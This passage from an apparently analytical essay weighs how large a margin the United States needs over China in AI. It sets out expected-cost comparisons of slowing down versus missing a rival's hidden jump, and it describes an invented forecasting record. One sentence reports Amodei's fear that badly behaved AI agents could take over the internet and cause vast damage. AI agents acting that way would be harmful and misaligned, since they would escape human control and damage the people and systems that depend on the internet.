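His limit may be too strict because it treats China's pace as independent of America's. A ChinaTalk article argues that Chinese companies gain a great deal by following closely behind, because they can distil American models and buy specialised data months later at a fraction of the price. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that America's advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months. If American companies held new models back for six more months, Chinese companies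 would have about six months' less progress to copy, and the real gap might hardly change.

In the earlier example, if a slower Chinese pace offset half of the lost time, a three-month slowdown would use up only 1.5 months of the lead. The chance of falling behind would drop from 7% to under 2%. The one-half figure is an assumption, not an estimate from ChinaTalk.

With those longer delays, a comparison of public releases would show China gaining up to six months, even if the American companies were as far ahead as before.

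### How large a margin is enough

Unseen progress by a rival is a good reason not to use up the whole measured lead. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they have this kind of margin. Others draw the stronger conclusion that there is no time to spare. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks saying that "every month counts".

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks no lead will ever seem large enough because people fear a hidden advantage. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed on general benchmarks, but people respond that China may have another advantage that will soon let it speed up. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of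 AI.

Qian examines several of China's supposed advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but nearly two-thirds of its consumption is industrial, and extra power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though some well-known researchers have returned to China. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so companies in both countries train their models mostly on the same, largely Western material.

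These are good reasons to lower the probability of a jump, but they can't rule one out. They are estimates from inputs, the kind of evidence that misled the CIA about Soviet uranium, and Qian's benchmark evidence covers only the models that companies have let others test. Her case is stronger when she asks for a number, because a general wish to be further ahead never gives anyone a reason to stop. If a safety margin has a stated size and reason, people can reduce it when it turns out to be too large.

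In the worked example, a three-month margin would cut the longest allowable slowdown from seven months to four without reducing the risk. Any missed jump in the assumed range would leave a true lead of less than four months, so a four-month slowdown has the same 10% chance of letting China pull ahead as one lasting just under seven. To halve that chance, the slowdown could last no more than 2.5 months, and to remove it, no more than one. In practice, the other uncertainties would make these thresholds less exact, but full protection would still use up most of the lead.

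### Comparing the two costs

Suppose that a government must decide whether to cancel a planned slowdown because a rival may have made a jump that nobody has seen. If it goes ahead and the rival has jumped, it pays the cost of a miss, *M*. If it cancels and the rival has not jumped, it pays the cost of a false alarm, *F*, which includes the accidents that the slowdown would have prevented. With a probability *p* of a missed jump, going ahead has an expected cost of *pM* and cancelling has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Cancelling is better when

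*M* / *F* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

| Evidence | Chance of a missed jump | Cancelling is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| All-clear | 3% | 31 times as much as a false alarm |
| No new evidence | 10% | 9 times as much |
| Warning | 29% | 2.5 times as much |
| Even odds | 50% | the same amount |

The formula assumes that cancelling would prevent the whole loss from a miss. If it would prevent only half of that loss, because the rival had already gained much of its advantage, each figure in the last column doubles.

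Those who want a margin are right if falling behind would be many times worse than an accident caused by rushing, or if there is a credible warning. If the two harms are similar and there is no such warning, Qian's side is right. Both harms could be enormous, so each side has to compare them rather than describe only one. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he also regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger.

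People disagree about how bad it would be to fall behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead covers, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination. Parrack thinks a lost lead might be recoverable. He estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power, and that a leading American company's advantage could let it do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart with equally capable models. If he is right, missing a rival's jump could lead to a period in second place rather than permanent defeat. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Donald Trump takes the opposite view and has said that "whoever wins AI wins".

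Beliefs about the prize also affect whether rivals can agree to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In the model, the more the winner stands to gain, the less often an agreement is rational for both players. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. This ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

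How much a safety measure would affect the race also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates are asking for would affect it by perhaps 1% to 2%. A missed jump would be hardly any worse with these rules than without them, so even a strong warning of one would be a poor reason to drop them. The possibility of a missed jump is a much better argument against a long pause by one country alone.

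### What to record

A forecaster who wants others to be able to score the next miss should save an entry like this one, which is invented, before the event:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Moonshot releases a model at least 7 points above its own trend on the ECI |
| Period | 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027 |
| Trend | 14 points a year, with a saved copy of the scores used to fit it |
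| Probability | 10% |
| Measured lead | 7 months, with an 80% range of 4 to 9 |
| Assumed release lags | Two months for Moonshot, three for the American leaders |
| Warnings | Source and date of each, with the probability before and after |
| Decision | Kept a planned three-month slowdown |

On the same dates each year, the forecaster should make an entry for every rival on a fixed list, including rivals that seem unlikely to do anything remarkable. Without those entries, nobody could calculate the false-alarm rate used in Bayes' rule. Recording the decision will help reviewers judge whether a warning changed what happened.

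Reviewers should add the date the rival first had the model, if it becomes known. If Moonshot had such a model in October 2027 but didn't release it until January 2028, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.01 if judged on released models and 0.81 if judged on what Moonshot could do by the deadline.
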